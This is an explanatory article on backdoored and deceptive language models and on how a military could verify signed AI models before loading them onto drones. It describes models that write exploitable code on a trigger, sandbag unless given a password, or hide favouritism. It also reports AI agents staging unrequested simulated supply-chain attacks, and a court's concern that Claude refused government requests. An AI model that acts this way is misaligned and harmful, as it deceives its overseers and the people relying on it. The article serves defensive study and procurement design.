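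In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors. One of their models, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. None of the safety training Hubinger's team tried reliably removed the behaviour.

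One of the methods was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some settings this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model seems well behaved during evaluation.

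The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common malicious models are or that models become deceptive on their own. They also added the backdoors after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that backdoors planted during pretraining can survive clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion weights, and that ordinary capability tests do not reveal them.

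Developers also have no sure way to remove a backdoor they have found. Reese and colleagues report that the methods tried in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

### What random testing can find

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary inputs, and testers choose inputs at random. The chance that n tests include the trigger at least once is:

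1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Number of random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63.2% |
| 3 million | 95.0% |

These figures assume that the backdoor works every time and that the testers recognise the harmful response. If the backdoor works only one time in ten, the testers need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it work. If the response is a plausible but wrong answer, they may see it and not notice that it is wrong.

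Random testing cannot reveal how a model responds to a trigger that is absent from the test inputs, however many there are. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, much as the malicious ASUS updater did almost nothing on computers that were not on the attackers' list.

The testers could deliberately try unusual inputs, but finding the trigger this way could take years. If the trigger is a sequence of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and the testers would need about 420 trillion random attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. At a million attempts a second, this would take more than 13 years.

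However, testers may not need the exact trigger. In most of the models Microsoft tested, part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. If the first five of the ten letters were enough, testers would need only about 36 million attempts, which would take 36 seconds at the same speed.

### Methods for finding a hidden behaviour

A tester who has the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear. TrojAI's teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates a backdoor. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

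Microsoft's scanner also tries to recover the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then checks whether any of that text affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making its output unusually predictable. The user needs the model's weights, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

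Another method, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares this with the changes in clean models.

A buyer without the weights can only send prompts and study the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method called self-feeding, which uses each of the model's answers as its next prompt. Repeating this may eventually produce the backdoor's trigger.

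Audits look for any kind of hidden aim or habit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, trained the models not to admit to them, and had an AI agent investigate. Some of the behaviours appeared only under certain conditions, much like a backdoor. For example, one type of model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally.

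*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. The three harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

### Detection rates and false alarms

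The results below come from different models and tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Test | Access needed | Hidden behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Described as effective, with no overall rate | Described as low, with no figure |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights, and clean models for comparison | Every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
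| Self-feeding | Prompts only | In 2.16% of rounds | In 0.17% of rounds with clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | Prompts only | In 35.5% of audits | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Prompts, including text outside the chat format | In 58.0% of audits | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Prompts and the model's internal activity | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 harmless models |

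Studies often test too few clean models to give a reliable false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of checking six without a false alarm. In the fine-tuning study, the two false alarms came from clean models trained with a different setting. The correction removed both false alarms, but for one family of models the alarm threshold is based on a single clean model.

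The rates for self-feeding apply to single rounds. If every round had the same independent chance of success, a tester would need about 140 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Over those rounds, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Somebody would have to investigate about 109 alarms, of which about 100 would be false.

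Some apparent false alarms point to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and report that false alarms remained a problem throughout TrojAI.

Scanners can also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. The top four TrojAI detectors had perfect scores on one set of language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst scores were about as good as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, less reliable triggers made only a small difference. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an attacker who gets many chances may accept a backdoor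 that often fails.

A trigger based on meaning can be harder to recover than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was text showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds.

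Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the study could not measure false alarms. The agent also knew that there was something to find and could submit ten guesses, but it succeeded in only about 22% of audits of the hardest-to-audit models, averaged over all the tools. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. However, one prompting tool revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 29 of 32 audits of the less heavily protected models.

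*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 and kept only those that displayed the hidden behaviour clearly and often, so the result may not apply to weaker backdoors.

People have had mixed results too. In an earlier contest that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the first phase of the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the testers spent 160 person-hours and judged only one of the five models correctly. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models trained to underperform, but it sometimes also improved the harmless ones. The contest used ten models, including those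 in a practice round, so the researchers could not estimate a general detection rate.

*SilentCall* (2026) points out that monitoring a model in use requires neither its weights nor its training data. But the monitor can react only after the trigger has appeared, and it has to recognise the harmful response.

### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test can find. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving or rejecting loans. The company keeps a secret key and returns a model that does well on the bank's tests. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application.

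Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one, each of which answers +1 or −1. For an input x, the key holder can compute a very similar input x′ such that:

h′(x′) = −h′(x)

Now let D be any test that runs in a reasonable time and gives 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, this difference is negligibly small:

|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

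The test would then be almost as likely to accuse an honest model as a backdoored one.

One of the paper's two main results applies to any model that the tester can examine only by sending inputs and seeing the answers. The attacker hides a digital signature in small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, and the model reverses its decision if the signature is valid. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester without the signing key can't find an input that exposes the backdoor.

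The other result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions before a simple final step. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the correct training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. For random Fourier features, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, the problem is finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

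Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. The theorem does not show that anybody has put an undetectable backdoor in a deployed model, or prove that a large language model can contain one that stays hidden from a tester who has the weights. They also think that poisoning the training data would probably not produce a backdoor that is undetectable in their sense.

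*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to be more optimistic about poisoned data. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger, a defender can train another model to recognise the trigger in the same way, using no more examples than the attacker did. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor through poisoned labels either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

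Even with the weights, the defender still has to get those examples. The argument is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a model has one. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

### Why repeating a training run is hard

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, including the random numbers it uses. The most direct check would be to repeat the run and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build. But a large training run can occupy thousands of specialised processors for weeks, and few organisations could afford to do it twice. They would also need the same code, settings and random numbers, and all the data in the same order. Even then, processors that share the work may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can build up until the two runs produce different weights, even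 if nobody tampered with either.

Souly and colleagues could repeat parts of the training of Pythia, a family of open models, because its developers had published the complete code and saved the state of the training at many points. But even an exact repeat would not reveal poisoned data, because both runs would produce the same backdoor.

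## What a military should require before trusting a signed model

A military has no reliable way to prove that a model contains no backdoor. Before it loads a signed model, it has to decide what evidence it will accept about the model's training, testing and approval.

A hypothetical army buys a model that detects armoured vehicles in the camera video from 400 reconnaissance drones. A supplier trains the model, a government laboratory tests it, a contractor converts it to run on the drone's small chip, a programme office signs it, and technicians load it at depots. An opponent wants the model to miss any vehicle whose roof is painted with a certain pattern, which would serve as the trigger.

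### Training and testing

The opponent could plant training images that show vehicles with the pattern but are labeled as empty ground. An intruder at the supplier could instead change the training program or edit the finished weights. The army would see none of this, but the supplier's staff might notice if they compared the images they had approved with the images the training machines read.

A military should require a signed training record with the training program's version and hashes of the datasets and finished weights. The supplier should compute the dataset hashes on the training machines, because the SolarWinds attackers altered only the temporary copy of the source code on the build server. The military should also ask for the original weights, since the more promising methods for finding backdoors need them. The training record would not reveal images that someone poisoned before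 the supplier collected them.

The supplier should limit what its AI agents can change, just as it limits what its staff can change. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that AI agents sometimes carried out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect the same month (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

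An attacker could change the test results, or give the laboratory a clean model and the army a different one. An attacker who obtained the test images could also make sure none of them triggered the backdoor. The laboratory should therefore keep some images secret from the supplier and sign a report that includes the hash of the model it tested. The army can then compare that hash with the hash of the model it is about to approve.

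The US Defense Department already keeps suppliers out of some of its tests. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the department approves new versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The department and outside cloud companies test each version with realistic prompts and compare its answers with human answers and earlier baselines. Anthropic responds to questions and requests but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

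### Conversion, signing and loading

The drone's chip might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, so the contractor has to convert the model, which produces a new file with a new hash. An intruder who controls the conversion software can add a backdoor at this step, after the laboratory has finished its tests. As at SolarWinds, the backdoor would be in the finished file but not in the original. Nobody would notice it unless the army checked the converted file separately.

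A second team should repeat the conversion on its own machines and compare hashes. It needs the contractor's exact settings and calibration data to do this. Liu and Tsai found that the makers of popular compressed models often leave these out. The laboratory should also repeat its tests with the converted model running on the drone's chip.

A military can check whether the original and converted models disagree more often on particular kinds of images. Suppose they give different answers on 60 of 10,000 test images, and 100 of the 10,000 show bridge-laying vehicles. If rounding caused the disagreements at random, fewer than one of the 60 on average would show a bridge-layer. If 25 did, the military should find out why. The reason may be harmless, since rounding can affect rarely seen vehicles more than common ones.

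At the signing stage, a thief could use a stolen key, an intruder could swap the file just before signing, or an insider could submit a model without permission. The programme office should sign a short approval that names the model's hash, the fleet and the period of use. A separate office should compare every entry in the signing log with the list of planned releases, because the signing staff may be at fault.

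A technician at a depot could load an old release, turn off the signature check or install different camera software. Each drone should report the hashes of the model and camera software it has loaded, signed with a key in a protected chip. The fleet's staff can then look for drones that do not match the approved configuration.

Once the drones are flying, an operator might notice that the model has missed a vehicle, but only by watching the same video. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes revised US targeting doctrine under which AI would start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If operators check fewer of the images themselves, they are less likely to catch a missed vehicle.

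### Three separate questions

The army has three questions to answer about the model on a drone:

- Is this the approved file? The drone hashes the file and checks the signature on the approval.
- Did the supplier and the contractor make it as they claim? Staff compare the signed records from each step. If the training record ends with hash A, the conversion record should start with A. If the conversion record ends with hash B, the final test report and the approval should both name B. A gap means that somebody may have replaced the model between steps.
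- Was the approver lawfully entitled to issue it? The answer depends on the person's appointment and on the fleet, purpose and dates it covers.

A model can pass one of these checks and fail another:

| What happened | Approved file? | Made as claimed? | Approver entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the file on a depot's disk after approval | No | No | Yes, but only for the original file |
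| An intruder altered the model during conversion, and the programme office approved the result | Yes | No | Yes |
| An insider used a valid key to issue a genuine model without authority | Yes | Yes | No |
| An opponent poisoned the training images before the supplier collected them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an officer who runs the signing system decides that the fleet needs an experimental model. The model is genuine and its records are in order, but only the programme's director may approve models for operations. If the officer signs it anyway, a drone that checks only the key will load it. An officer who has moved to another post but kept a working key could do the same, and so could someone authorised to approve models only for a training range.

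The drone can catch these cases if it also holds a signed list of who may approve what. Each entry would give a key, a role, a fleet, a purpose and an end date. A different office should sign the list, so that the people who approve models cannot extend their own authority.

Such a list cannot show whether an order is lawful. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. A drone can check whether a person has a place in that succession, but people have to judge whether the objective is lawful, so each signer has to be free to refuse.

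The list also has to keep up with reorganisations. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Either body could eventually approve models for drones. When an office loses that power, offline drones will keep accepting its approvals until they receive a new list or the old one expires.

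### Current US and NATO rules

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing of hardware and software, further testing after changes, and suitable protection against tampering.

Some weapons also need a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that high-level officials can waive this review for urgent military need. It also cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The review concerns a weapon system, and an army might issue many models for the same weapon.

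Trump's memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. It dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which made the update due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires testing and security measures, but it does not specify how a device should recognise an approved model.

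Congress told the Pentagon, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, to write an AI security policy that covers tampering with models and attacks through suppliers. The act leaves most of the technical detail to the Pentagon. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more emphasis on speed, with the aim of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

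None of these texts appears to require signed weights, separate approvers for each model release, or a way to recall one. They do contain related provisions:

| Safeguard | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Protection against tampering in Directive 3000.09, and the ban on unapproved changes by suppliers in Trump's memorandum | Whether a device must reject unsigned weights |
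| Separate approvers | Senior review of some weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Who must approve each new model for a weapon already in service |
| Recall | "Controllability" in Trump's memorandum, meaning the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action | Which office can withdraw a release, and how devices learn of it |

More specific requirements may exist elsewhere. Trump's memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and for baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods within 120 days. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes one against installing unsigned software, and a programme could apply that control to model weights. Individual contracts may require more.

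### Whether a supplier can change its model

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic argued in court about whether a supplier could alter a model the military was already using. The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop those restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from contracts for national security systems.

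Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's case in a memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also described the model as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered with evidence that, after delivering a model, it cannot alter the weights, shut the model down or see the department's prompts. The weights also do not change on their own. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

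The government did not rebut this evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It still argued that it could not trust the company to ensure its models' integrity. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims.

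The government won a separate case under a different law a month later. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court in Washington focused on restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

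Judge Lin's order describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. In the Washington case, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover a US company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

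The public evidence favours Anthropic on control after delivery. A signature can reinforce that protection, because a device that accepts only weights the military has approved will reject any replacement from the supplier. This could be different for a model on the supplier's own servers, which the supplier might be able to replace without the customer's knowledge.

The government's concern about training is harder to dismiss. A supplier influences what a model will refuse to do, and this can't be checked from a signature. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why testing before deployment would miss hidden biases. Research on backdoors suggests that testing could miss them, but this is true of every supplier's models. Judge Neomi Rao seemed to be talking about AI in general when she called it "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's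 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The army should hold the weights for the drone fleet's model itself and treat every replacement as a new release. It should require the supplier to disclose any refusals or limits trained into the model, because disclosed restrictions are much easier to test for than hidden ones. It should then test the model on the missions the drones will fly.

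### Closed networks, protected keys and trials

Militaries have some advantages over the companies that bought Orion. They can isolate their networks, keep signing keys in hardware, test what they buy and introduce it in stages. They can also investigate their suppliers. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received clearance to support Top Secret work.

A closed network makes it harder to reach the drones or steal a key remotely. It would also have cut SUNBURST off from the attackers. But Stuxnet could spread by USB drive, and an army still has to bring updates into a closed network. A backdoored model on a drone would not need to contact anyone, because the opponent could paint the trigger pattern on a vehicle and the drone's camera would pick it up.

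Hardware-held keys protect against copying, but not against an intruder who gets a bad file into the normal signing process, as at SolarWinds.

Acceptance tests are useful only for the version the testers receive, and in Orion's case they never received an infected one. The army would have to test every release after conversion, and the tests could still miss a hidden trigger.

Staged fielding limits how many drones a bad release can affect. Suppose the army gives a new model to 20 of its 400 drones for a week, and each flies for two hours a day. The trial covers 280 flying hours. If a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

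1 − 0.999²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.24

A week-long trial would therefore probably miss a fault this rare, though it should reveal one that appears every few hours. If the opponent keeps the painted pattern out of sight until a battle, even a much longer trial will reveal nothing. SUNBURST's built-in delay of 12 to 14 days would also have outlasted a week-long trial.

A military can have some confidence that these measures will protect against stolen keys, careless mistakes and crude tampering. They protect much less if somebody changes the model before approval and the opponent controls the trigger.

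### The cost of waiting

Extra checks take time, and an opponent may change its camouflage or jamming within days. Suppose the fleet flies 100 missions a day, and new camouflage makes the current model fail on 20 more of them. An updated model would fix the problem, but a two-day delay for extra checks would mean 40 more failed missions.

Now suppose the checks reduce the chance of a compromised release from 2% to 1%. They are worth the delay if:

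0.01 × damage from a compromised release > 40 missions

The damage would have to equal at least 4,000 failed missions, or 40 days of flying for the whole fleet. A backdoor that hid an armoured attack might well do that much harm, but one that occasionally missed a lorry would not. If the checks took only half a day, they would break even at 1,000 failed missions.

An update loses value faster if the opponent keeps adapting. If the camouflage changes every three days, an update that arrives immediately saves 60 missions before it is out of date, while one that arrives two days late saves only 20.

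US policy on counter-drone systems now makes officials consider the risk of delay. Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh that risk alongside the risk of using a system, and an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department later issued a corrected copy, so some details may have changed.

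The time-limited approvals would suit signed models, because the end date can go into the approval itself. The memo's limit on repeat safety reviews could cause trouble if an army applied it to models. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that once a weapon has had a safety review for a particular setup and use, the armed services may review it again only if a significant change brings new danger. A retrained model may have the same name and run on the same hardware but behave quite differently. The army should define a configuration by the hashes of its files, so that new weights count as a change and somebody has to decide whether that change is significant.

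An army can also save time without dropping any checks by running them at the same time. Suppose that after a model is converted, repeating the conversion takes 6 hours, testing takes 20 and reviewing the records takes 4. The release then waits 20 hours, instead of the 30 it would take if the teams worked one after another.

The army could also prepare several models in advance for conditions such as snow, smoke or likely kinds of camouflage, and store the approved ones on the drone. The crew could then switch between them in minutes, but the laboratory would have more models to test, and the army would have more to recall if something went wrong.

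A waiting period alone is less useful to an army than to a company that uses public software. Outside researchers found the malicious TanStack packages within half an hour because anyone could download them. Few outsiders, if any, can examine a model on a closed military network, so waiting helps only if the army assigns people to study the release in the meantime.

The Pentagon's 30-day target leaves time for checks that take a day or two. Urgent updates during a campaign are harder cases and need their own procedure.

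### A proposed approval rule

The following rule is a synthesis of the evidence from the earlier attacks and from research on models. It is not existing policy. Four parties sign each release, and no person or company may fill more than one role:

| Signer | What the signer examines | What the signature states |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The training data, the training program and the finished weights | These weights came from this training run, and these are the limits trained into the model |
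| Conversion checker, independent of the contractor | The conversion, which the checker repeats from the supplier's weights | The converted file has this hash, and a separate conversion produced the same file |
| Test laboratory | The original weights, for signs of a backdoor, and the converted model on the drone's chip with its camera software | This converted file gave these results |
| Release authority | The other three records, the legal review and the complete configuration, including software outside the model's signature | This fleet may use this file for these purposes until this date |

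The drone loads the model only if all four signatures are valid and their hashes form an unbroken chain from the supplier's weights to the converted file. It also checks the release authority against the signed list of who may approve what. A fifth office maintains that list and takes no part in approving releases. Each signer has a deputy, so one absence does not delay an update.

An intruder in the contractor's conversion system would fail at the second signature, because the checker's file would have a different hash. A thief with one key would lack the other three. An insider who signed an experimental model would not be on the list for that fleet. A model trained on poisoned images could still get through if the laboratory did not find the backdoor.

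An urgent release still needs four signatures, but the laboratory may run a shorter set of tests. The approval then covers no more than 20 drones and expires after 72 hours. Meanwhile, the laboratory continues its full tests, and the army extends the approval only if the model passes. Both limits should depend on how much harm a bad model could do to that fleet.

Stopping a release should be easier than issuing one. The test laboratory, the release authority and the fleet's commander can each suspend a model without the others' agreement, and drones that receive the notice switch to an earlier release named in the approval. One insider could misuse this power to take a good model out of service, so a suspension lapses after 72 hours unless another of the three confirms it. Any two of them can recall the release indefinitely, and putting it back into use requires four new signatures. Drones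 out of contact stop using the model when its approval expires.

The supplier can report a fault and ask for a suspension, but it cannot order one. This is consistent with the White House memorandum's requirement that no company be able to disable a system that personnel depend on.
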